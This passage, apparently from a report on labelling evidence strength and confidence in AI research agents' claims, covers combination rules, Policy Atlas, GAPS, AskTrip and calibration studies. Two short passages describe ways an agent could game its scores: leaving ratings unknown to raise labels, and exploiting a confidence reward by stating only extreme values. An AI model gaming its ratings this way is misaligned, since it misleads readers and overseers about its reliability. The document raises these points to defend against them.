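The result changes because claim A is one level ahead on two ratings and one level behind on the third. If v₂, v₃ and v₄ are the numbers assigned to levels 2, 3 and 4, claim A has the higher average only if:

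2 × (v₄ − v₃) > v₃ − v₂

This inequality is true with the original numbers (2 > 1) but false with the new ones (2 > 3). Anyone who numbers the levels 1 to 4 and averages them has therefore decided, probably without noticing, how much complete coverage is worth relative to an independent test. JADE's website weights and GRADE's equal steps also assume equal spacing.

Developers could replace the assumption with data by counting how often claims at each level hold up and using those percentages as the numbers. The ranking would still depend on which percentages they used. In the 2024 study of updated Cochrane reviews, 93% of high-certainty estimates stayed unchanged, compared with 76% of moderate and 65% of low ones. Claim A ranks higher with those numbers for levels 4, 3 and 2, but claim B ranks higher with 95%, 85% and 60%. The Cochrane figures describe GRADE's levels, though, and nobody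 has published equivalent figures for coverage, freshness and reliability.

Taking the lowest or highest rating avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the levels. But each level still has to mean the same thing on every rating. If the developers had been more lenient about reliability and given the manufacturer's tests a 3, the two claims would have tied on their lowest rating.

Taking the lowest rating also produces a lot of low labels. Three ratings with four levels each can combine in 64 ways, and the label is 1 for 37 of them and 4 for only one. Grading errors push the label down further. If all three ratings should be 3, but the grader independently marks each one level too low 10% of the time, the label will be too low 27% of the time. Taking the highest rating biases the label upward instead.

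An unknown rating should cap the label, whichever rule combines the ratings. Otherwise, an agent could improve its labels by not estimating some ratings. For example, a claim with coverage 1, freshness 4 and reliability 4 has an average of 3 and a lowest rating of 1. If the agent records coverage as unknown and uses only the other two ratings, both figures rise to 4.

### When strengths can compensate

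Freshness can't make up for poor reliability. A source can establish a claim about the present only if it was right at the time and nothing relevant has changed since. If the chance that it was right is 80%, the chance that nothing has changed is 69%, and the two are independent, the chance of both is about 55%, which is lower than either. Similarly, including all of a manufacturer's tests doesn't make them independent of the manufacturer.

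Low coverage hardly matters for a claim about what a document says, because the document is enough to check it. For a claim about a drug's effect, one good trial out of twenty is much weaker support, because the other nineteen may disagree. Developers can account for this difference by setting separate caps for each kind of claim, whereas an average treats a missing source as equally serious in both cases.

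### Policy Atlas

Policy Atlas is an open-source AI tool developed by Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation. It searches academic papers and policy documents for evidence on what governments could do about a problem. According to Nesta's *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking*, about 100 people across UK government departments had piloted it by September 2026, and it had supported more than 1,000 searches.

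Nesta's *Using AI to generate policy blueprints* describes an early version in which a language model rated the evidence for each policy from 1 (anecdotal evidence) to 5 (a robust randomised trial with a large sample). The model also rated each policy's predicted impact, but on a scale from 1 (speculative claims) to 5 (strong causal evidence). Both scales therefore measured evidence, so a policy with a tiny but well-proven effect could score highly for impact.

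Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* explains why the team abandoned a five-star score generated by a model. The model rated different types of document inconsistently. Users couldn't tell how it had arrived at a rating, even though each one came with a short explanation. The team concluded that a single rating compressed too much information for users to understand or challenge it.

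The replacement separates the judgement from the score. GPT-4.1-mini classifies each document as relevant or not from its title and abstract, and GPT-5.2 uses the same text to assign it to a category of evidence. Each category has a fixed base score, from one star for expert opinion to five for systematic reviews and meta-analyses. Simple rules then adjust the score, for instance by lowering it for causal studies with small samples. GPT-5.2 also rates its confidence in the category, and the tool uses the category only if that rating is above a threshold. Users see the category and the model's explanation for it.

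Nesta tested three models with two prompts each on 90 documents that people had labelled. GPT-5.2 did best, choosing the right category for 69 of them (76.7%). With so few documents, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 84%, and picking the best of six combinations on the same sample slightly inflates the result. Nesta gives no comparable figure for the old star score. The percentage also counts all mistakes equally, although some affect the score more than others. Nesta gives randomised trials and quasi-experimental studies (which compare groups without assigning them at random) the same score, so confusing the two doesn't affect the score, but mistaking an opinion piece for a systematic review adds four stars.

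Even perfect classification would show only what type of study a document reports. Stegenga's objection to evidence hierarchies fully applies, since a badly conducted trial gets the same stars as a good one of the same size. Abstracts rarely give enough detail about allocation concealment or missing data to tell the two apart. Nesta accepts some loss of precision to keep the scale simple, and notes that low-ranked qualitative studies may be exactly what someone working on adult social care needs.

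Policy Atlas also groups documents into themes (clusters of similar policies) and gives each theme an overall score. It takes the highest qualifying score in the theme, then caps it for weaknesses such as small samples, reliance on one study or a low density of evidence. This is more sensible than averaging the documents' scores, because a good systematic review is no weaker for being grouped with ten opinion pieces.

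However, the highest score is sensitive to a single mistake. If each of ten weaker documents had a 5% chance of being wrongly placed in the top category, there would be a 40% chance that at least one was. The confidence threshold reduces this risk, and so does the cap on single studies if only one document reaches the top. None of the caps Nesta names deals with disagreement, so a theme could score well because of one favourable review even if several later trials contradicted it. A high score also doesn't mean that the policy works, since an excellent review may have found that it doesn't.

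### GAPS

Ranking sources by type can also determine what an agent reads. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that tests AI systems on 92 clinical questions based on a US lung cancer guideline. A research agent writes the marking scheme for each question.

The agent first puts the question into PICO form, as GRADE reviewers do. It then looks for clinical guidelines, then systematic reviews and meta-analyses, then randomised trials, and then observational studies and sources of definitions. If it finds too little, it first accepts a broader population, then related comparison treatments, then surrogate outcomes, but keeps any details that matter for safety. It records conflicts between sources and gives priority to higher-level evidence on matching patients. Finally, it summarises the evidence and grades its certainty, considering risk of bias, consistency and directness.

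Chen and colleagues call this order the GRADE hierarchy, but GRADE has no such hierarchy. A guideline is a set of recommendations based on evidence, not a type of study, and GRADE panels produce guidelines rather than grade them. Putting guidelines first can save time, but the agent may then rely on an old guideline when a newer trial contradicts it. The agent's document collection makes this more likely, because it contains the guideline and the papers found by following citations back up to three steps, but excludes later papers that cite the guideline. This keeps a benchmark stable, but a research agent that worked this way couldn't find out that its evidence was out of date.

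GAPS scores answers with a mixture of averaging and a veto. An answer earns credit for each required element and loses some for each error:

score = (credit earned − penalties) / maximum credit

The score is limited to the range from 0 to 1. With hypothetical weights, an answer that earns 9 of 10 points and loses half a point for a minor error scores 0.85. If an answer contains a critical safety error, such as a dangerous dose, it scores 0 whatever else it gets right.

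Chen and colleagues compared the automatic marking with marking by five senior clinicians and found 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.77. These figures measure agreement on marking answers against a finished scheme, so they don't show that the agent graded the certainty of the evidence well.

Evidence labels could use the same kind of veto. If the cited page doesn't support the claim, or the only supporting paper has been retracted for invented data, the label should be low even if coverage and freshness are rated highly.

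### AskTrip

AskTrip answers clinical questions using Trip Database, a search engine for medical evidence. In just over a year, AskTrip's developers have tried one label, two scores, a combined label and two separate ratings.

AskTrip began in June 2025 with a single evidence level. Trip Database's *AskTrip quick analysis of the first questions* (2025) reports that, of the first 147 questions, 61% got "high", 20% "moderate", 11% "good" and 8% "limited". Readers might not know whether "good" is better or worse than "moderate". The level also described only the evidence, so a poor answer could get a high rating because it cited systematic reviews and guidelines.

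In spring 2026, Trip Database described a replacement with two scores, each from 1 to 3. The evidence strength score drew on GRADE and covered study type, consistency and directness, with deductions for reviews, trials and guidelines that had methodological problems. The answer quality score covered whether the answer addressed the question, used the evidence faithfully and drew conclusions of the right strength.

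The example question was whether 10% salicylic acid in yellow soft paraffin is the same as ordinary petroleum jelly. The closest article that AskTrip found concerned a different concentration for an unrelated condition, so evidence strength was 1. Answer quality was 3, because the answer correctly explained the chemical difference and what salicylic acid does to the skin, and acknowledged that there was no direct comparison. The average of the two scores is 2, the same as for an answer that misused excellent evidence (3 for evidence and 1 for quality), though a reader would need to treat the two answers very differently.

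Trip Database planned to release the new score in early May 2026. It came out on 25 June as one headline rating, "Answer Confidence", instead of two. According to Trip Database's *AskTrip turns one today* (2026), the rating reflected both the strength of the evidence and how well AskTrip had answered the question.

The combined label soon misled a clinician and a medical student. Trip Database (2026) reported on 1 September that the clinician had asked about radiation therapy for osteoarthritis. AskTrip's answer was cautious and called the treatment investigational. A green box beside it read "Good" to express confidence in that cautious answer, but the clinician and the student at first thought it meant that AskTrip's answer was more favourable to the treatment than another tool's.

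Eight days later, Trip Database's *User feedback on the AskTrip Answer Score* (2026) announced that the coloured overall score had been removed. AskTrip now shows two ratings in a neutral design, one for the evidence base and one for answer quality. The separate scores therefore reached users four months later than planned, after a combined version had failed in the way the original design was meant to prevent. This is one incident, not a trial, and the colour may have done as much harm as combining the ratings.

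Both ratings still apply to a whole answer. If an answer contains a well-supported claim about a treatment's benefits and a poorly supported one about its harms, the evidence rating can't be right for both. The evidence rating also reflects only the evidence AskTrip found, so it doesn't measure how much of the relevant evidence that was.

### A single label or a profile

A profile, which shows the separate ratings together, takes longer to read than a single label but is easier to challenge. Someone who knows that an outside laboratory has confirmed the first laptop's battery life can reject the reliability rating of 2 and keep the other two ratings. If they saw only a combined label of "moderate", they wouldn't know what to correct. A profile can also reveal a serious weakness that an average would hide. The audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues kept its measures separate, so readers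 can see that YouChat scored well for citation thoroughness even though no listed source supported most of its relevant statements.

But a profile can fail if readers don't understand its parts. In Trip Database's *AskTrip Phase Two Testing*, some testers liked the panel that evaluated the evidence, while others found its terms unclear or thought it repeated the answer.

A single label is still useful for deciding which claims to check first. A reasonable compromise is to show the lowest rating with its reason, such as "2: only the manufacturer has tested this", and let readers open the full profile. This is longer than "moderate", but readers can see what would change the label. If coverage is unknown, the short label should include that.

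In July 2026, the medical search service OpenEvidence (2026) also announced a grading feature, EvidenceGrade, which grades the evidence cited under each AI answer. It uses the GRADE framework, according to *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026). Like AskTrip's evidence rating, EvidenceGrade doesn't show which studies the system missed.

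### An audit trail for each label

AskTrip gives the fullest public example of an audit trail. Trip Database's *Lifting the lid* (2026) follows a question about Aquablation, which uses a jet of water to treat an enlarged prostate. The page shows how AskTrip interpreted the question and which searches it ran. The searches returned 292 results. AskTrip removed duplicates, scored the remaining 202 for relevance, prioritised 26, extracted evidence from 10 and cited 8.

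The page also breaks the overall label, "High", into eight parts. Evidence base and answer quality each scored 3 out of 3. The other six were source quality, actionability, directness, consistency, clarity of the effect and sufficiency, and all were favourable. Almost any rule for combining these parts would give "High", but the published walkthrough doesn't include the rule, so a reader couldn't work out which label direct but inconsistent evidence would get. Source quality also includes directness, which has its own entry, so the same strength may count twice. According to the walkthrough, AskTrip skipped no documents during extraction, but it doesn't cover what happened to the 16 that were prioritised and not extracted.

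A complete record would let someone else recalculate the label. Besides the search log, it needs the following:

| The record should contain | What a reader could challenge |
|---|---|
| The exact claim and what kind of claim it is | Whether the agent rated the claim that the reader relies on |
| The passages for and against it, with links | Whether the source supports the claim, and whether the agent ignored a conflict |
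| Each rating, with its criteria and the facts behind it | A particular judgement, such as treating a loaned laptop as a minor problem |
| The date of the data and of the last check for changes | Whether the evidence is still current |
| The number of known origins and how each relates to the claim | Whether several pages repeat one source |
| The combination rule, including any caps or vetoes it applied | Whether one weakness should limit the label |
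| The model and instructions that produced the ratings, and any changes by a person | Whether the agent graded its own work |

For claim A, the record would show ratings of 4, 4 and 2, a rule that takes the lowest, and a list of tests that all came from the manufacturer. If an independent laboratory later measured 12 hours as well, the agent could raise reliability to 3 and recalculate the label as 3. If the laboratory measured 8 hours, the agent would have to record the disagreement and probably reword the claim, not just change the reliability rating.

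## Spurious precision and how readers understand labels

A label or number is spuriously precise when it draws finer distinctions than the evidence or the rating method can support. For example, averaging the three ratings for the first laptop's battery gives 3.33, a figure with two decimal places from a scale with only four levels. The ratings can't support the conclusion that 3.33 is better than 3.2, though a reader might draw it. Words can be spuriously precise too, if a scale has separate names for levels that raters can't tell apart.

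### Where spurious precision comes from

One cause is having too many levels. Suppose developers replace four levels with scores from 1 to 10, and the scores have a standard deviation of 2. One trained person using GRADE has a reliability of about 0.5, and if graders do as well here, the typical error in a score is:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability) = 2 × √0.5 ≈ 1.4

Two claims' scores would then have to differ by about 4 points before a reader could be 95% confident that the gap came from the evidence and not from grading error. Averaging four independent graders' scores would cut this to about 2 points, but most of the ten levels would still add no information.

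Decimals can also come from a conversion table. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) have some models state their confidence in words, which are then converted to numbers. "Somewhat high" becomes 0.65, "high" 0.7 and "very high" 1.0. The table therefore makes the step from "high" to "very high" six times as large as the step from "somewhat high" to "high", regardless of the model's actual confidence. The researchers adjust the scores afterwards, but an agent that printed "65%" straight from the table would be reporting the number conventionally assigned to "somewhat high" rather than a measurement.

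Exact arithmetic on rough inputs has the same effect. Multiplying the earlier 80% chance that a source was right by the 69% chance that it is still current gives 55.2%. But if the 80% is a guess that could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, and the 69% could be anywhere from 64% to 76%, the result could range from 45% to 68%, so even "55%" looks more exact than it is.

Meta-analysts use the term "spurious precision" differently. *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research* (Irsova, Bom and colleagues, 2025) calls a study's result spuriously precise if its reported precision exceeds what a correctly specified analysis would give. For example, pupils who share a teacher tend to have similar results, so a researcher who treats them as independent will usually report too small a standard error. Researchers may also try different control variables until a result becomes statistically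 significant, which can inflate the effect and shrink the standard error at the same time. Meta-analyses usually weight studies by the inverse of the squared standard error, so halving a study's standard error quadruples its weight. In some of the paper's tests, a simple unweighted average did better than widely used corrections. The paper's own correction, MAIVE, replaces the reported precision with the precision predicted from the study's sample size, because sample size is harder to manipulate.

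This problem can also affect evidence labels. If a confidence interval is too narrow, it may not cross GRADE's threshold when the correct interval would, and reviewers then won't lower the rating for imprecision.

### Confidence as a number

The main alternative to a grade is a numerical confidence for each claim, such as an 85% probability that it is correct. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of claims at that confidence level that prove correct. The table shows hypothetical results for 200 claims from one agent.

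| Stated confidence | Claims | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 78 | 78% | 12 points |
| 70% | 60 | 39 | 65% | 5 points |
| 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (claims in group / all claims) × |share correct − stated confidence|

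Here it is 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.085, where 0 is perfect.

A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. The agent got 139 of the 200 claims right, or 69.5%. If it had given every claim a score of 69.5%, its ECE would have been zero, but the scores wouldn't have helped readers choose which claims to check. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate correct claims from incorrect ones (0.5 is chance level).

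### Three methods from 2026

*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that updates its confidence as it works. The agent splits a topic into small questions and answers each one by repeatedly thinking, searching and reading. After each step, a trained part of the model produces a new confidence score. Yuan and colleagues intend this score to reflect how well the evidence so far supports the current conclusion, not the probability that the final answer is correct.

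In a published example, the agent researched the investor Duan Yongping. Its first search returned a sentence listing three of his principles, and its confidence was 3. It then opened the page, which in the published log contains only the same sentence, and its confidence rose to 8. The agent had learned nothing new, so the jump may reflect reading a page more than what the page contained.

Yuan and colleagues tested calibration on xBench-DeepSearch, a set of difficult search questions, so "correct" means a correct answer to one of those questions. Their agent had a normalised ECE of 0.34, compared with 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.39 for GPT-4o. The improvement is small, and the test compares the score with correctness, which the score wasn't designed to predict. They didn't check whether high-scoring claims in finished reports were right more often than low-scoring ones. They also say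 the method significantly increases users' trust, but their experiments measured benchmark answers and report quality, not trust.

In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained small search agents to bet on their answers. The agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to answer questions from eight benchmarks, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a benchmark answer. Without special training, stated confidence could be almost meaningless. One model gave a confidence of "9" the same probability (0.57) whether its answer was right or wrong.

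In a study by Xu and colleagues, agents stated their confidence after their last search and again after answering. The earlier figure was better calibrated in all four models compared, and further tests suggested that it largely determined the later one. Developers might therefore get a better-calibrated rating by asking an agent about its evidence before it answers.

The training reward for each confidence statement was:

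reward = (2q − 1) × c

Here q is how closely the answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1, and c is the stated confidence, limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. An agent with a confidence of 0.9 gains 0.9 if right and loses 0.9 if wrong. In the main test, this training cut the average ECE from 0.518 to 0.178 and raised the AUROC from 0.552 to 0.712, while accuracy stayed at about 37%. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts all of a model's scores in the same way, reduced the ECE to 0.151, but its AUROC was only 0.538, so it barely helped tell right answers from wrong ones.

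The reward has a theoretical flaw, because it doesn't favour honest probabilities. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.2 × c, where c is the stated confidence, so it is highest when the agent claims 0.9. If the chance is 40%, the expected reward is −0.2 × c, which is highest at 0.1. An agent that fully exploited this reward would use only two confidence levels, and anything finer would be spurious. The Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 or 0), avoids this because it is lowest on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability. But a rival method that used the Brier score did slightly worse in the same test, with an ECE of 0.188 and an AUROC of 0.682.

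Abbasli and colleagues score individual claims, which is closest to what a label on each claim requires. A model splits an answer into claims of at most 15 words. Each claim's confidence combines how often it reappears when the model answers the question again (frequency) with how confident a model is when it checks the claim (verification):

confidence = α × frequency + (1 − α) × verification

The weight α, between 0 and 1, can differ for each model and set of questions. A claim counts as correct if evidence supports it. With GPT-4o, the ECE was 0.006 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but 0.412 on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.370, so wrong claims tended to get higher confidence than right ones. A model that has learned a misconception repeats it every time and confirms it when asked to check.

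A developer who tested only trivia would have thought the system almost perfectly calibrated. Even the ECE of 0.006 is less exact than it looks, because the same set-up had an ECE of 0.022 on the questions used to choose α.

All three papers test models well behind today's best, and none shows that confidence matches accuracy for the claims in a long report. They also define "correct" differently, which matters for a claim like "Emu3 generates better images than SDXL". That claim has no benchmark answer, so Xu and colleagues' test couldn't score it. Under Abbasli and colleagues' definition, a checker that read only the Emu3 paper could count it as correct. An agent that displays "85%" therefore has to tell readers whether that is how often such claims are true, how often the evidence supports them, or how often the cited page says them.

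### The cost of fine distinctions

Suppose an agent marks some claims 83% and others 87%. To find out whether the second group really is right more often, someone has to check enough claims at each score. The approximate number for each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). With p₁ = 0.83 and p₂ = 0.87, the required sample is about 1,250 claims at each score. The table compares this with the samples needed for wider gaps. It assumes each check takes ten minutes, about as long as clinicians needed per question in Polzak and colleagues' study.

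| True shares correct | Claims to check at each score | Total checking time |
|---|---|---|
| 83% and 87% | 1,250 | 417 hours |
| 85% and 95% | 140 | 47 hours |
| 80% and 90% | 200 | 67 hours |
| 60% and 85% | 46 | 15 hours |

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but claims from the same report often share a source or a misunderstanding. If each report supplies ten claims at a given score and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the number of claims needed can nearly double. Developers would also need separate tests for different kinds of claim, and would have to repeat them whenever they changed the model.

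Even coarse scales can lack enough data to tell their levels apart. In the 2024 study of updated Cochrane reviews, 93% of high-certainty reviews and 76% of moderate-certainty reviews were unchanged. Reliably detecting a gap of that size takes about 67 reviews at each level, but the study had 29 high-certainty and 45 moderate-certainty reviews.

### The case for finer numbers

Coarse labels discard information. Suppose claims marked 95% and 75% are right that often, but an agent calls both "likely". A reader who needs to be 90% sure could have relied on the 95% claims and checked the rest, but can't tell them apart when they share a label. Labels also exaggerate small differences at the boundaries between them. If "very likely" starts at 90%, claims at 89% and 91% get different labels, while claims at 75% and 89% get the same one.

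In 2018, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues reported that rounding forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament into a few broad bands made them less accurate. But those forecasts were about questions with clear outcomes, which many claims in agents' reports don't have.

Numbers are also easier to score and correct. If claims marked 90% are right 78% of the time, as in the invented example, developers can have the agent display 78% instead. They can't tell whether "moderate" is too generous until someone decides what share of moderate claims should hold up. ICD 203's undefined confidence levels have this problem.

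Developers can keep most of both advantages by storing the exact score in the audit record and showing readers only the distinctions that tests support. If tests can't separate claims scored 83% from those scored 87%, the agent could show both as "80–90%".

### How readers interpret probability words

Even a well-tested label fails if readers misunderstand it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the intended probability in each. Some volunteers had no guide to the probability terms, some could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and others saw a numerical range beside each term.

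The IPCC defined "very likely" as a probability above 90%, but a quarter of volunteers interpreted it as below 70%. Their estimates were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions. Without numbers in the text, the median estimate for "very unlikely", which the IPCC defined as below 10%, was 33%. Including numbers lowered this to 17%, and reduced the share of all estimates that fell outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%.

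The optional table helped less. When volunteers could open the table, only 13.5% of the ranges they gave for the four main terms fitted the IPCC's definitions, compared with 6.1% when they had no guide. A legend at the end of an agent's report would probably help no more.

Some of the confusion may have come from four sentences that the researchers reworded to balance the terms, which produced double negatives such as "unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". But misreading was also common in a much larger survey of 10,000 people in 24 countries. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% interpreted the terms as the IPCC intended, and 40% did so when they also saw the numbers.

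Readers also notice how wide a range is. When Budescu and colleagues narrowed the printed range for "very likely" to five percentage points, the volunteers' own ranges shrank from 23 points to 11. This is useful if the writer knows the probability that precisely, but readers will probably also believe an agent that prints "83–87%" based on a guess. Budescu and colleagues recommend using words and numbers together, with ranges only as narrow as the evidence justifies.

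### What readers assume without a label

*The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) tested how people respond to labels for the quality of evidence. In two online experiments in autumn 2020, 2,140 American adults saw a graphic showing that eye protection reduced the chance of catching or passing on covid-19 from 16% to 5.5%. Everyone saw the same figures, but some people were told the evidence was high quality and others that it was low quality. A third group in the second experiment saw no label. The table shows average ratings from the second experiment on a scale from 1 to 7.

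| | Low quality | No label | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the information | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Effectiveness of eye protection | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Likelihood of wearing it | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

The "low" label reduced trust and perceived effectiveness. It also made people less willing to wear eye protection in the first experiment, but the effect was unclear in the second. Calling the rating "certainty" instead of "quality" did not change these judgements, although people found "quality" slightly easier to understand.

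Schneider and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between "high" and no label, and concluded that people had responded to unlabelled evidence as if it were high quality. This conclusion is a little too strong, because the averages for trust and effectiveness without a label were about two thirds of the way from "low" to "high", and the confidence interval for the difference in trust between "high" and no label only just included zero. They also suggest that people may instead assume unlabelled evidence is of average quality and react more strongly to bad news than to good.

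On either explanation, if an agent labels only the claims it has managed to grade, readers may trust the ungraded ones more than those marked "low". This is another reason to mark ungraded claims "coverage unknown" instead of leaving them unlabeled.

Other studies are more reassuring for communicators who may worry that admitting weak evidence damages trust in general. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) state their conclusion in their title, *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* similarly argues that openness about how sure we can be may make public health messages seem more trustworthy. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the experiments on eye protection, because people can trust an honest source more while relying less on one of its weaker claims, and the label is meant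 to reduce that reliance.

### When "low certainty" sounds like "doesn't work"

People who saw the "low" label rated eye protection as less effective, even though the figures were the same. This may be partly reasonable, since early or flawed studies often exaggerate effects. But it is a mistake to conclude from low-certainty evidence that a treatment doesn't work. Under GRADE, low certainty means only that the effect is in doubt, and showing that a treatment doesn't work would require separate evidence.

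This distinction became part of a public dispute in 2025. Gordon Guyatt and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada had conducted three reviews of the evidence on puberty blockers, hormones and mastectomy for young people with gender dysphoria (distress over a conflict between a person's sex and gender identity). The New York Sun's *New Research Raises More Doubts About Safety and Benefits of Gender Transition* covered the publication of two of the reviews in January. According to The Advocate, the reviews rated the evidence as low or very low certainty. The Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine (SEGM), a group critical of these treatments for minors, funded the research, as gidmk notes in *A Fight Over Evidence-Based Medicine And Gender Affirming Care*.

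On 14 August, Guyatt and four colleagues published a statement about the use of their findings. Gender Clinic News' *Activist-biased medicine?*, which criticises the statement, quotes its main points. Guyatt and colleagues feared that people would use the reviews "to justify denying care", and called it "unconscionable to forbid clinicians from delivering gender-affirming care". They added that respect for patients' autonomy is especially important when certainty is low or very low. According to The Advocate, Guyatt also told the health news site STAT that low-quality evidence "doesn't mean it doesn't work. It means we don't know". In the same interview, he called patients' own accounts "quite good evidence" that they had benefited, a judgement separate from the reviews' ratings.

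Critics saw the statement as political. The journalist Benjamin Ryan (2025) wrote that Guyatt's team had given in to activist pressure and taken sides over US bans on puberty blockers and hormones for minors. SEGM argued that the team appeared to believe patients could demand any treatment, whatever its risks and benefits. According to Mother Jones, Guyatt called this "nonsense" and said they had never written anything close to it. McMaster said it had no plans to change the statement.

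The dispute combines a question about evidence with one about policy. GRADE's definitions settle only part of the evidence question, since a low certainty rating doesn't show whether these treatments work. The rating alone can't settle the policy question either, because people who agree on what it means can still disagree about restrictions. Some may support them because they think possible harms to minors call for better evidence first, while others may oppose them because they give more weight to autonomy or to patients' reports of benefit.

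People can also cite the ratings accurately while arguing for a policy. In testimony to the US Senate, Miceli criticises the studies behind the evidence of benefit and describes that evidence as consistently rated low or very low, which isn't the same as claiming that the treatments don't work. Supporters of the treatments point out that much standard medicine also rests on low-quality evidence, and Mother Jones gives cancer drugs as an example. This shows that doctors often act under uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether they should in a particular case.

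An agent summarising such evidence could mislead readers in either direction. Readers may take "no good evidence supports this treatment" to mean that the treatment fails, and "studies report benefits" to mean that it works. A clearer label would include the uncertainty, as in "Low certainty: studies suggest a benefit, but the true effect could be very different." The agent should reserve "little or no effect" for claims with evidence that the effect is small.

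None of the experiments above tested labels on an agent's claims, so developers would need to try their wording on readers before using it. For example, they could show people a labelled claim about a treatment and ask whether the treatment works, doesn't work or has uncertain effects. A similar question might have revealed that readers took AskTrip's green "Good" as an endorsement of the treatment.
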